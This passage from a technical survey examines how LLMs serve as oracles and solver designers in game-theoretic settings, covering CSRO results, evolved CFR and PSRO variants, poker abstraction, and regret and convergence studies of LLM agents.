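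AlphaEvolve had the lowest population exploitability of the CSRO versions, at 25.2 ± 20.3, but the ranking is uncertain because LinearRefinement with summaries scored 31.6 ± 12.4. The score of a single match between two random players has a standard deviation of about 26 points, and taking the worst of 43 noisy averages inflates the measured exploitability. Hennes and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that AlphaEvolve's return was low because weak programs soon drop out of the equilibrium mix, so the search gets no reward for learning to beat them.

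The best CSRO aggregate score also calls for caution, because it is the highest among 14 versions that all faced the same 43 bots. Small changes to the prompt changed the score substantially. LinearRefinement scored −44.3 when it received summaries of the top five opponents instead of their code, and −125.8 when it received the code of opponents above a minimum weight. Hennes and colleagues suspect that the equilibrium often puts nearly all its weight on the newest program, so the minimum-weight filter would leave the LLM with only one opponent's code. They also report that CSRO with refinement was less exploitable than the Gemma agents of every size, but this holds for only three of the seven refined versions.

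### Leduc poker

The second test was Leduc poker, the six-card game from the section on solvers, played over 100 hands. There were only three test bots. One played an equilibrium strategy of the single-hand game, computed with CFR+, a faster variant of CFR. The second always called, and the third folded whenever it could. The table shows chips won per match against each bot, followed by the three scores.

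| Method | vs CFR+ | vs always call | vs always fold | Population return | Population exploitability | Aggregate score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSRO, AlphaEvolve | −4.4 | 110.3 | 42.0 | 49.3 | 4.4 | 44.9 |
| CSRO, LinearRefinement | −9.8 | 83.8 | 57.3 | 43.8 | 9.8 | 34.0 |
| CSRO, ZeroShot | −19.6 | 99.7 | 41.0 | 40.4 | 19.6 | 20.7 |
| PSRO with deep reinforcement learning | −58.4 | 57.7 | 40.7 | 13.3 | 58.4 | −45.0 |
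| CFR+ | 0.0 | 62.1 | 57.4 | 39.8 | 0.0 | 39.8 |

More search lowered population exploitability here, from 19.6 with ZeroShot to 4.4 with AlphaEvolve, while PSRO with a neural-network oracle scored 58.4. AlphaEvolve also beat CFR+ in aggregate, but only because it won so much more from the bot that always calls. CFR+ did better against the other two bots. The program that seeded the search also never folds, so the new programs had to beat that kind of opponent from the start, which may have helped.

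The score of 4.4 is a weak measure of how exploitable the programs are. The most damaging bot in every case was CFR+, so the score is the loss to an equilibrium strategy, which, as the pennies game showed, is not designed to exploit mistakes. A harder test would train an opponent specifically to beat the final mix of programs.

### What the programs look like

The rock-paper-scissors program with the highest population return, 238.3, would have placed between second and third in the original competition. It contains 32 predictors, each of which predicts the opponent's next move from a different pattern, such as the last few moves or a repeating cycle. A correct prediction adds one point to a predictor's score, and all scores shrink by 1.5% per round, so recent success counts more. Each predictor's vote is weighted by the fifth power of its score, so a predictor with twice the score of another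 has 32 times the influence. The program then plays the move that beats the winning prediction.

The best Leduc program keeps counts of how the opponent responds to raises and uses them to calculate the value of a bluff. Suppose the pot holds 4 chips, a raise costs 4, and the program has a 20% chance of winning if the cards are shown. Checking is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 chips. If the opponent folds with probability $f$, the program values a raise at

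$$4f + (1-f)(0.2 \times 12 - 4) = 5.6f - 1.6,$$

which is more than 0.8 when $f$ exceeds 43%. The program therefore bluffs constantly against the bot that folds and gives up bluffing against the bot that calls. It always takes the action with the highest estimated value and never mixes, so an opponent who has read the code could predict its choices.

CSRO's main advantage over neural networks is that people can read such rules, but the comments can't be trusted without checking the code. The comment at the top of the Leduc program describes a "bravery" parameter that adapts to the opponent. In a short conference version of the paper, Hennes and colleagues say that inspecting the code reveals such parameters, among other things, but the code printed in the full paper has none. A false comment could also mislead the oracle if it were included in the summary of an opponent.

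### How much the model already knew

Rock-paper-scissors and Leduc poker are standard research games, so Gemini has probably seen strategies for them. Hennes and colleagues acknowledge this for rock-paper-scissors, but they argue that the oracle's success shows reasoning rather than retrieval, because the oracle still has to write a new response to a particular mix of programs that it sees only in the prompt.

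Their ablation, which removed all information about the opponents to see what it contributed, supports part of this reply. ZeroShot's population exploitability rose from 66.7 to 614.2, so the model clearly used that information to avoid heavy losses. But the population return barely changed, going from 130.2 to 135.3. Prior knowledge seems enough to write programs that beat most of the 43 bots.

The best rock-paper-scissors program also resembles the competition winners, which kept a large set of predictors and followed whichever was doing best. The model may have learned that design in training, and since the winners are among the test bots, it may have learned about its test opponents too. But the program's opening comment describes its predictors as a superset of its competitors', which suggests that the model built on the code in its prompt. It probably drew on both its training and the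 prompt.

Another experiment shows how much prior knowledge can help. In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) had GPT-4o write programs for Car Tag, a chase game on an infinite plane. The pursuer is faster but can't turn sharply, while the evader is slower and can turn at will. The pursuer has 1,000 time steps to catch the evader, which scores higher the longer it survives.

Each method produced 250 programs per side. The simplest kept one pursuer and one evader and had the LLM improve each in turn after seeing how they did against each other. Another, Quality-Diversity Self-Play, kept an archive of programs. A new program was added if it was different in kind from those already there. Otherwise, it replaced the most similar one if it performed better. The open-loop baseline, a control, showed the LLM a previous program but no results.

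The open-loop baseline's best pursuer still beat two human-designed pursuers, as did the best pursuers from the two methods with feedback. The baseline's evaders were weaker. Quality-Diversity Self-Play was the only method with strong programs on both sides, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Dharna and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had already learned to write good controllers from textbooks and public code.

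A game with newly invented rules would better separate knowledge from reasoning. The generated betting games in which frontier models chose their own moves are an example, but none of these studies tested an LLM oracle on such a game.

### Why the equilibrium guarantee fails

*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced double oracle, the algorithm behind PSRO. In its example, a robot crosses a building while an adversary decides where to place sensors. For any given mix of sensor positions, a shortest-path algorithm finds the robot's lowest-cost route exactly. That route is the robot's best response, and its cost is a lower bound on the value of the game. If the cost is 10, no strategy can do better against that mix, so the value is at least 10. The adversary's best response gives an upper bound in the same way. When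 the two bounds meet, the algorithm has found an equilibrium. If it stops earlier, the gap between the bounds shows how far from equilibrium it might be.

With an LLM as the oracle, the lower bound disappears. If the LLM's best route costs 10, there may be another that costs 6. In the symmetric games that CSRO plays, let σ be the current equilibrium mix, $b^*$ what a true best response would earn against it, and $\hat b$ what the LLM's best program earns. Then

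$$\hat b \le b^*, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{exploitability}(\sigma, \sigma) = 2b^* \ge 2\hat b.$$

A winning program proves that the mix is exploitable, but $b^*$ could still be large if the search doesn't find one. CSRO always runs for 20 iterations, so it doesn't stop when it fails to find a winning program.

*Online Double Oracle* (2021) proves the weaker guarantee of an ε-equilibrium, but this requires an oracle that always comes within ε of the best response. *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2020) proves that the algorithm can reach an ε-equilibrium in finitely many steps even when players have infinitely many strategies, but the proof requires exact best responses. No one has established a value of ε for an LLM. Neural-network oracles have the same problem, so *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) calls its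 result an "empirical equilibrium". It notes, as an exception, that a strategy that holds the attackers to zero captures must be a best response, however the oracle found it, because the attackers cannot make fewer.

Calling the LLM more often helps only to a point. Suppose each call has an independent probability $q$ of producing an improvement. The chance that $k$ calls all fail is $(1-q)^k$. With $q$ = 1%, a hundred calls all fail 37% of the time, and three hundred all fail 5% of the time. So after 300 failures, one can be 95% confident that this model with this prompt produces an improvement in less than about 1% of calls. If the model would never produce an improvement, $q$ is zero and no number of calls is enough.

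In *Game of Thoughts*, Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025) prove that an LLM-based loop reaches an equilibrium if the LLM has a nonzero chance of proposing each strategy and the loop runs long enough. The proof relies on the loop eventually adding every strategy in the game, which is infeasible for 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors. Common sampling settings can also break the first condition by cutting off unlikely text. A version of the loop that stops when the LLM proposes nothing new may stop while a better response exists.

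Kempinski and colleagues used Llama-2-70B, a 2023 model, to propose single actions rather than programs. Their PSRO variant repeatedly asked the model how it would respond to a strategy drawn from the current equilibrium mix, then added the most frequent answer without checking its payoff. In Colonel Blotto, where two players divide their troops among battlefields and the winner gets 1 point from the loser, a best-responding opponent could still gain 0.27 points per game. A variant that responded only to the previous round's strategies cycled, and a best-responding opponent could gain the maximum of 1 point per game against it.

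The Blotto game had only 45 strategies per player, so a short program could have tested all of them and found the exact best response. The classical guarantee would then have applied. Using an LLM as the oracle makes sense only when such a search is impossible.

Double oracle can be impractically slow even when its best responses are exact. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, describe a game in which two players each pick a whole number below some limit. The bigger number wins 1 point, or 2 if it is bigger by exactly one. In the only equilibrium, both players pick the largest number allowed. But the best response to a population whose largest number is 57 is at most 58, so the largest number rises by at most one each round. With a limit of 2²⁰, double oracle takes about half a million rounds to reach the equilibrium from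 a typical random start.

An LLM that understood the rules could propose the largest number immediately. Adding that number to the population ends the search, even though it usually isn't a best response. For example, it earns 1 point against 57, while 58 earns 2. LLM-PSRO keeps only the candidate that earns the most against the current mix, so it would discard the largest number if the LLM had also proposed 58.

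## Designing the solver itself

An LLM can also write the algorithm that finds the equilibrium and leave the playing to ordinary code. It writes new versions of a solver, and a program runs each one on small games, where it can compute exploitability exactly. The versions with the lowest exploitability are kept.

### Evolving the rules of CFR

In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (February 2026), a Google DeepMind team used AlphaEvolve with Gemini 2.5 Pro to look for better versions of CFR, starting from CFR+. In each round, AlphaEvolve picked a successful program, Gemini edited it, and the new program ran for 1,000 iterations on four training games. Its score was the exploitability of the final strategies, divided by the number of players.

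The LLM could change three parts of the algorithm:

1. **How regret accumulates.** CFR's running total is $R_t(a) = R_{t-1}(a) + r_t(a)$, where $r_t(a)$ is the regret for action $a$ at iteration $t$.
2. **How regret becomes a strategy.** CFR gives each action a probability proportional to $\max(R_t(a), 0)$.
3. **How strategies are averaged.** CFR gives every iteration the same weight, while CFR+ gives iteration $t$ a weight of $t$.

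The winning program, VAD-CFR, is long and has more than a dozen tuned constants. For example, it tracks how much regrets fluctuate, forgets old regrets faster when they fluctuate more, and multiplies new positive regrets by 1.1. The researchers removed its parts one at a time and then wrote a simpler version, WOP-CFR, with three changes to CFR. The first is to discount old regret:

$$R_t(a) = d_t\, R_{t-1}(a) + r_t(a), \qquad d_t = \begin{cases} \dfrac{t^{1.5}}{t^{1.5}+1} & \text{if } R_{t-1}(a) \ge 0 \\[2ex] \dfrac{t^{-0.1}}{t^{-0.1}+1} & \text{if } R_{t-1}(a) < 0 \end{cases}$$

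At iteration 100, a positive total keeps 99.9% of its value and a negative one keeps 39%. An action with a regret of −10 is therefore back to about −0.1 after five iterations if it adds no new regret, and the solver can use it again as soon as it does well. The second change is to the strategy:

$$\sigma_{t+1}(a) \propto \max\!\Big(0,\; d_t R_t(a) + \frac{r_t(a)}{1 + t/100}\Big)^{1.5}$$

Here $d_t$ depends on the sign of $R_t(a)$. The added term counts the latest regret a second time, as a forecast of the next one. With the exponent, an action with twice the regret of another is 2.8 times as likely to be chosen. The third change leaves the first 500 iterations out of the average and weights later ones by $t^2$.

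Much of this is close to discounted CFR (DCFR), which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm designed in 2019. DCFR's usual settings use the same exponent of 1.5 for positive regrets and the same $t^2$ weights. Its exponent for negative regrets is 0, which halves them at every iteration, so −0.1 is a small change, although the paper calls it extreme. Forecasting also comes from an earlier variant, predictive CFR+, so the search mainly found a new combination of existing techniques.

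Compared with seven hand-designed variants on 18 games, VAD-CFR had the lowest exploitability on 15 and WOP-CFR on 14, and both were always in the top three. In three-player Leduc poker, VAD-CFR reached an exploitability below 0.001, while most hand-designed variants levelled off higher. In Liar's Dice with six-sided dice, VAD-CFR only matched DCFR.

### Does selection on four games overfit?

The training games were three-player Kuhn poker, two-player Leduc poker, four-card Goofspiel (a bidding game), and Liar's Dice with five-sided dice. AlphaEvolve did not use the other 14 games for selection. The table shows how each change to VAD-CFR affected exploitability, with 1 meaning no effect. Each figure is a geometric mean over the middle half of the games.

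| Change to VAD-CFR | Training games | Held-out games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No tracking of fluctuations | × 7 | × 1.07 |
| No boost to positive regrets | × 9 | × 1.6 |
| No forecast and no exponent | × 11 million | × 8 |
| Same discount for all regrets | × 16,000 | × 12 |
| No delay before averaging | × 180,000 | × 100 |
| WOP-CFR | × 6.3 | × 0.76 |

The huge factors are possible only because VAD-CFR's exploitability was almost zero on some training games. The first row shows clear overfitting, since tracking fluctuations cuts exploitability sevenfold on the training games but barely changes it on other games.

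WOP-CFR's 24% improvement on the 14 held-out games is less convincing than it looks, because the researchers chose the algorithm's parts after seeing how each one affected those games. All of the held-out games except Colonel Blotto and two versions of Battleship also belong to the same families as the training games.

The discount test used an exponent of 1.5 for all regrets, so it shows that a solver should discount negative regrets quickly but not that an exponent of −0.1 is better than DCFR's 0. The delay may also be tuned to the 1,000-iteration test, since a user who runs only 500 iterations would get no average strategy. All the results come from a single evolutionary run, so another run might find different rules.

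### Evolving meta-solvers for PSRO

The same team had the LLM rewrite PSRO's meta-solver, with separate versions for choosing the mixture that the oracle responds to and for choosing the final strategy. The oracle and the payoffs were exact, so any difference came from the meta-solver.

The evolved version, SHOR-PSRO, blends a form of regret matching with a distribution that favours the policies currently earning the most. The blend turned out to be unnecessary, since exploitability on the held-out games fell by about 4% without it. The researchers' simplified version, PM-PSRO, keeps regret matching but changes what it accumulates. Ordinary regret compares a policy's payoff with what the current mixture earns. PM-PSRO compares it with the plain average over all $n$ policies:

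$$g(a) = u(a) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} u(b)$$

PM-PSRO's meta-solver subtracts the plain average of the policies' payoffs, which breaks regret matching's guarantee. Suppose Row's three policies earn 1, 0.9 and 0 whatever Column does, so Row should always use the first. The average is 0.633, so the first policy gains 0.367 regret in every round and the second gains 0.267. The meta-solver then plays the first 58% of the time and the second 42%, however long it runs, and earns 0.042 less per round than the first policy alone. Ordinary regret matching subtracts the mixture's payoff instead, so it drops the second policy once the mixture earns more than 0.9. SHOR-PSRO's code also subtracts the plain average.

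The flaw may matter little inside PSRO, where a meta-solver can help by guiding the oracle towards good new policies. After 100 PSRO iterations, both versions had the lowest exploitability on 12 of the 18 games, compared with baselines that included Nash equilibrium and ordinary regret matching. They also beat every baseline on 1,000 random tables of each kind, with three to five players and 20 to 100 actions. This is better evidence against overfitting, because random tables share no structure with the training games. The researchers left out two-player tables because a linear program solves those exactly.

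### When selection rewards winning

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz et al., 2026) applied the approach to Monte Carlo tree search. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote general search rules, such as how to choose the next branch to explore and how to use the result. It also wrote game-specific code that suggests moves, evaluates positions and guesses hidden cards. The selection process kept programs that won more than PUCT, a standard search algorithm, and did not use exploitability.

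The researchers then measured exploitability in three small games. They ran the search 20 times at every information set and used the share of simulations that went to each action as a mixed strategy. They computed exact best responses with a sequence-form linear program, which avoids listing exponentially many complete plans by using the probabilities of a player's sequences of moves as variables. The table gives exploitability per player with 1,000 simulations per search.

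| Method | Kuhn poker | Leduc poker | Liar's Dice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random play | 0.458 | 2.374 | 0.781 |
| PUCT | 0.170 | 1.517 | 0.570 |
| Evolved search rules | 0.124 | 0.952 | 0.566 |
| Also evolved move suggestions and evaluations | 0.151 | 0.907 | 0.475 |
| Also evolved guesses about hidden information | 0.129 | 1.207 | 0.570 |
| CFR, 100 iterations | 0.008 | 0.096 | 0.022 |

The evolved search rules clearly beat PUCT in both poker games, but the best evolved combination in each column is still 9 to 21 times as exploitable as plain CFR. CFR balances actions across information sets, while tree search concentrates more on one action as simulations accumulate, which a best responder can exploit.

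The evolved guesses rely on an opponent's actions to reveal something about their cards. This helped against the opponents used in evolution, but a best responder can exploit it by bluffing. In Leduc poker, exploitability rose from 0.907 without the guesses to 1.207 with them, although the second figure has a standard error of 0.17.

The general rules transferred better. Over five evolutionary runs, they ranked above PUCT in 65% of the 50 training games, 62% of 19 held-out games and 70% of 360 games the researchers generated from rules on Wikipedia. When a trained neural network supplied the evaluations, the figure was 53%, indistinguishable from a tie.

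### Shrinking a game before solving it

Some games are too large even for CFR. Poker programs therefore use abstraction, grouping similar hands into buckets and playing all the hands in a bucket the same way. CFR solves this smaller game, and the program uses the resulting strategy in the full one. Sorting hands well normally takes specialized code that calculates their chances of winning.

*Abstraction Agent* (Li and Huang, 2026) gives this job to GPT-5.5. The model proposes several features based on a description of the game, such as how close a hand is to the best possible one, with examples of what scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 mean. It then scores every hand on each feature, in batches of 20 to 30 hands. Ordinary code removes features that barely vary or duplicate others, groups hands with similar scores, and runs CFR.

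The tests used two no-limit Texas hold'em endgames with one card to come. The baseline grouped hands by their average chance of winning. The table shows exploitability per player in the full endgame, as a percentage of the pot.

| Buckets | GPT-5.5, first endgame | Baseline | GPT-5.5, second endgame | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 4.37 | 3.35 | 13.59 | 10.88 |
| 50 | 1.42 | 1.92 | 4.83 | 5.92 |
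| 100 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 2.56 |

The model's features separate hands with the same chance of winning that call for different play, such as a steady pair and a hand that depends on the last card. This helps only when there are enough buckets. A stronger baseline, which also calculates how much the last card could change each hand's value, reached 0.53% and 2.54% with 50 buckets, so exact calculation is still better where available. Two older open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, did worse than the simple baseline at both 50 and 100 buckets.

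GPT-5.5 was surely trained on a lot of text about poker, so Li and Huang also tested it on a game they invented, ROVER Trials. Each player has a hidden rover with a power, a grip and a favourite terrain. After a round of betting, one of five terrains appears, and the rover that travels farther on it wins. GPT-5.5's buckets gave 8% to 34% lower exploitability than buckets based on expected distance.

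That baseline is easy to beat because it doesn't account for a rover's favourite terrain. A rover gets 10 extra points on that terrain, which adds 2 to every rover's expected distance, so the baseline plays a mud specialist and a sand specialist the same way even after mud appears. GPT-5.5 was roughly level with a baseline that also measured how much distance varies. The game still shows that the model can build useful features without having read a strategy guide.

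### Which solvers have proofs

*Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (2025) recounts that, even in the worst case, the total regret of the standard CFR variants grows no faster than the square root of the number of iterations. Running 100 times as many iterations therefore cuts the bound on regret per iteration tenfold. VAD-CFR, WOP-CFR, SHOR-PSRO and PM-PSRO have no convergence proofs. Some human designs have the same problem, and *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) describes substantial gaps in the theory of widely used regret-matching variants.

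A missing proof hardly matters in a small game, because a program can compute the exploitability of the answer. It matters most in games too large for that check, but the CFR and PSRO experiments covered only games with fewer than 350,000 information sets. With abstraction, CFR's guarantee applies only to the smaller game, and a bad grouping can make the strategy highly exploitable in the original one.

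An LLM can also help design a solver with a proven guarantee. Li and Li (2026), in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, used OpenAI's Codex to look for polynomial-time algorithms for two-player payoff tables with entries between 0 and 1. Codex proposed and refined the candidates and developed the proof. The resulting algorithm guarantees an ε of about 0.3095, which is still loose but improves on the guarantee of just above 1/3 given in the first section.

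Their approach builds on LegoNE, a system that assembles algorithms from standard steps and derives a worst-case bound for each. In one older algorithm, for example, Row starts with any strategy $x$, Column plays a best response $y$ to it, and Row then mixes $x$ equally with a best response $z$ to $y$. Row could gain by switching strategies only in the half of cases where it plays $x$, and Column only in the half where Row plays $z$. Those gains are at most 1, so each player's expected gain is at most ½, which makes the result a ½-equilibrium. LegoNE writes such facts as inequalities and uses an optimizer to find the largest gain they allow. The bound holds for games of every size, so there are no test games to overfit. LegoNE grew out of work like *The Search-and-Mix Paradigm in Approximate Nash Equilibrium Algorithms* (2023), which used a program to compute the bounds of published algorithms.

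### What it costs

Li and colleagues estimate that each of their evolutionary runs cost about $5,400 in Gemini 3.5 Flash usage at list prices and produced roughly 6,400 candidate programs. This figure excludes the cost of the computers that tested the programs. At the same prices, an agent that reads and writes 1,000 tokens per move costs about one cent per move. One run therefore costs as much as about 514,000 moves, or 514 of the 1,000-round rock-paper-scissors matches from the previous section. The finished search rules can choose moves without an LLM, although in the held-out games they relied on new heuristics written from each game's rules.

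Abstraction Agent needs only about a dozen model calls per run, and the same scores can be used for 20, 50 or 100 buckets. It spends most of its computing time on CFR.

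## Whether repeated play brings the agents to an equilibrium

The solvers in the previous section compute an equilibrium before anyone plays. Players may instead reach one by adapting to each other from round to round. Game theorists have proved that some simple ways of adapting lead to an equilibrium of some kind, and LLM agents sometimes adapt in these ways. But a repeated game has more equilibria than a single round of it, so it matters whether the agents reach an equilibrium of the single round or of the repeated game.

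### One round or many

In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation earns each player 3 and mutual defection earns each 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets −5. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

Now suppose that after every round there is a 75% chance of another. Both players start by cooperating, but if one defects while the other cooperates, the other defects for the next three rounds and then cooperates again. Cooperating throughout earns an expected 3/(1 − 0.75) = 12. Defecting once earns 5, then nothing for three rounds, then an expected 0.75⁴ × 12 once cooperation resumes, for a total of about 8.8. Neither player gains by defecting, so cooperation is an equilibrium of the repeated game. Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium.

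If both players know which round is the last, cooperation breaks down. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both defect in it. A defection in the round before then can't be punished either, because both will defect in the last round anyway, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

### Keeping regret low

A player with low regret has earned nearly as much as the best fixed action would have. Suppose that after $T$ rounds no player's regret exceeds $\varepsilon T$. Then for every player $i$ and every action $a$,

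$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(a, a_{-i}^t) \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(a^t) + \varepsilon.$$

Suppose a mediator picks one of the $T$ rounds at random and tells each player to repeat their move from it. The inequality means that no player gains more than ε by committing to a fixed action before hearing from the mediator. The mediator's recommendations therefore form an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. This is weaker than the correlated equilibrium of the first section, in which players also don't gain by disobeying after they hear their own recommended action. In two-player zero-sum games, low regret also brings the players' average strategies close to a Nash equilibrium.

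Measuring regret reveals failures that action frequencies don't show. When the two copies of Llama-3-70B alternated in step at matching pennies, the losing copy could have broken even by always playing Heads. If a win earns 1 point and a loss −1, its regret stayed at 1 point per round.

Cooperation also counts as a mistake when play is measured by regret. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player earns 3 per round by cooperating but would have earned 5 by defecting against the same moves. The calculation holds the other player's moves fixed, although a defection would have changed them.

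Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, measured the regret of GPT-4 and other models of that period. In each round, the model received the loss each action would have brought in every earlier round, then output a probability for each action in the next round. The prompt didn't mention regret. The researchers computed the scores from these probabilities, so the models' difficulty in choosing actions at random didn't affect them.

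A low-regret player's total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. GPT-4 passed statistical tests for this on most sequences of random losses and on losses that followed a steady trend or a wave. It also passed in most repeated games, including 50 random three-player and 50 random four-player games, often with lower regret than standard algorithms. The tests are fairly lenient. One checks only whether regret per round usually falls, so a player whose regret per round fell from 2 towards 1 and stayed there would pass.

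In runs of 500 rounds, GPT-4o received only each action's total loss so far. On one type of random sequence, its regret after $t$ rounds grew roughly as $t^{0.85}$, compared with $t^{0.6}$ for follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL). FTRL is a standard algorithm that favours actions with low past losses but limits how much its action probabilities can change. Ten times as many rounds would therefore cut GPT-4o's regret per round by 29% and FTRL's by 60%.

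GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo failed on two simple sequences with two actions. In one, the action with the lower loss alternated, and the other action's loss varied randomly between 9 and 10. GPT-4 had handled the same pattern well without the noise. In the other, an adversary saw the model's probabilities each round before assigning a loss of 10 to the more likely action and 0 to the other. A player who puts all the probability on one action each round then loses 10 every round, while always playing the better of the two actions would have lost at most 5 per round on average. A player can avoid this by keeping the probabilities nearly even and slightly favoring the action with the lower total loss so far.

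To correct such failures, Park and colleagues proposed a training objective that penalizes a model for its regret on the worst sequence of costs:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \max_{\ell_1, \dots, \ell_T} \text{Regret}_\theta(\ell_1, \dots, \ell_T).$$

Finding the worst sequence is hard, so in practice the researchers sampled sequences, with the option of giving more weight to those with high regret. Like the exploitability reward in VERGE, this training needs no correct answers. Small transformers trained this way did about as well as FTRL on both sequences on which GPT-4 had failed. The researchers also proved that, for the simplest kind of transformer, with a single linear attention layer, the best possible weights reproduce a form of FTRL. In random repeated games, though, GPT-4 had lower regret than the trained models.

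### Learning the opponent's strategy

A player could also work out what strategy the opponent is following and respond to it. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, always best-respond to those beliefs, and never rule out what actually happens. John Nachbar later showed that these conditions can contradict each other when they must hold after every possible history. In 2022, Thomas Norman avoided this contradiction, outside a certain class of games, by requiring the conditions to hold only along the path that play actually takes.

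Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, extends this line of work to LLM agents, which don't reliably choose the best action given their beliefs. In Kang's model, a player draws one guess about the opponent's strategy, with probabilities that match the player's beliefs, and best-responds to that guess. Kang calls this posterior-sampling best response (PS-BR). If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and $p_k$ is the player's belief in guess $k$, the expected loss compared with a true best response is at most

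$$D = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2.$$

$D$ is the chance that two independent draws from the player's beliefs differ. If the opponent is one draw and the player's guess is the other, the player's response is optimal when they match and loses at most 1 when they differ, so the expected loss is at most $D$. With beliefs of 90% and 10%, $D$ is 0.18, and with 99% and 1% it is about 0.02, so the loss approaches zero as the player becomes certain.

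The theorem is that, with probability 1, play eventually comes and stays within any chosen ε of an ε-equilibrium of the rest of the repeated game. It doesn't establish how many rounds this takes or which equilibrium the players reach. The theorem needs the following assumptions for PS-BR players.

- Each player updates beliefs by Bayes' rule over a finite menu of possible opponent strategies.
- The menu contains the opponent's actual strategy, with a probability above zero.
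- Play eventually exposes every wrong guess that would change the player's best response.
- Players carry out the plans they select.
- The game is outside the class that Norman's result leaves out.

The last assumption excludes rock-paper-scissors and the pennies game from the first section. The test compares two payoffs for each player: the most the player can get from a single fixed action when the opponent best-responds to it, and the lowest payoff to which the opponent can hold the player. It excludes a game if the first payoff is lower than the second for every player. In the pennies game, the first is 1 for both players, while the second is 1.75 for Row and 1.5 for Column. So the theorem does not cover the games where LLMs' failure to mix does the most damage.

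The assumption about the menu is the hardest to believe. The menu has to include the opponent's whole rule for playing, which is complicated if the opponent learns and samples. Kang's experiments used menus of simple deterministic strategies, and a PS-BR player doesn't follow one of those. The menu is even less likely to include the rule followed by another company's agent running on a different prompt. It is also doubtful that LLMs update like Bayesians in play. Kang cites evidence that they can do so in stable, repetitive settings, but also a study in which models' stated probabilities didn't fit their decisions.

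The experiments used two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model. They played at least 200 rounds, with a 75% chance of another round after the 200th and each round that followed. Kang compared three decision rules:

- **Base** picks an action directly, with the model's own reasoning switched off.
- **SCoT** (social chain of thought) predicts the opponent's next move and then responds to it.
- **PS-BR** has the model pick the opponent's strategy from a menu, then simulates several strategies of its own against it and uses the one that earns the most.

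In rounds 190 to 200, nearly all play matched either a one-shot equilibrium or the cooperative equilibrium that Kang chose for each game. SCoT and PS-BR scored 100% on this measure in all five games, and Base did so in four. These results agree with another of Kang's theorems, that players who predict only the next move can still converge to a one-shot equilibrium.

In the next experiment, the prompt described the cooperative equilibrium and told each agent to expect the opponent to follow it. Base and SCoT scored 0% in every game, while PS-BR scored almost 100%. In a third experiment, agents had to learn the payoffs from noisy observations. The table shows how often play matched the cooperative target.

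| Game | One-shot equilibrium | Cooperative target | PS-BR | PS-BR, payoffs unknown | Better of Base and SCoT, payoffs unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bach or Stravinsky | Both at the same concert | Meet in the pattern the prompt gives | 100% | 78.6% | 0% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Both defect | Both cooperate | 99.5% | 72.7% | 15.0% |
| Promotions | Both shops discount | Shops take turns discounting | 100% | 75.9% | 3.6% |
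| Samaritan | Helper helps, recipient shirks | Helper helps, recipient works | 99.5% | 79.1% | 5.0% |
| Lemons | Low quality, no purchase | High quality, purchase | 100% | 75.0% | 10.0% |

PS-BR's success shows that looking ahead matters, since a player who considers only the next move has no reason to cooperate. It is weaker evidence about the model itself, because the simulation did the planning, the prompt named the target, and both players used the same procedure with suitable menus. Kang also didn't test the model with its normal reasoning switched on, which is how most people would use it.

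### Best-responding to the average

Fictitious play, in which players best-respond to the frequencies of past actions, can cycle forever. Lloyd Shapley's 1964 example amounts to rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1 and a tie or loss scores 0. The only equilibrium is to play each action a third of the time.

Suppose Row starts with Rock and Column with Paper, and players who are indifferent repeat their last action. Row switches to Scissors to beat Paper, Column then switches to Rock, Row to Paper, Column to Scissors, Row to Rock, and Column back to Paper. The seven successive pairs of actions last 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19 and 29 rounds. Each lasts longer than the one before because a player needs more new evidence to outweigh the growing record of past play, so the frequencies of their actions never settle. This doesn't necessarily hurt the players, because someone wins every round of the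 cycle and together they earn 1 per round, compared with 2/3 at the equilibrium.

Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, recall that multiplicative weights, a low-regret algorithm, also cycles in Shapley's game. Low regret therefore doesn't guarantee a Nash equilibrium outside zero-sum games, even on average. They give a polynomial-time test for whether a proposed cycle is stable, meaning play returns to it after a small disturbance. The test gives the same answer for continuous versions of fictitious play and multiplicative weights. Fictitious play does converge on average in two-player games where one player has two actions.

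Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play*, adapted fictitious play to strategies written in ordinary language. An LLM writes an initial strategy for each player. In every round, it combines each player's past strategies into a single summary, then writes each player a new strategy against the other players' summaries. After four rounds, each player's final strategy is a summary of all the strategies that player has tried.

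The researchers compared this method with other ways of prompting Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in 13 games and negotiations. They measured strength as the average payoff against the other methods' strategies. To measure robustness, they froze a strategy while an LLM attacker revised its own ten times, and recorded the frozen strategy's lowest payoff.

| Method | Strength | Robustness |
| --- | --- | --- |
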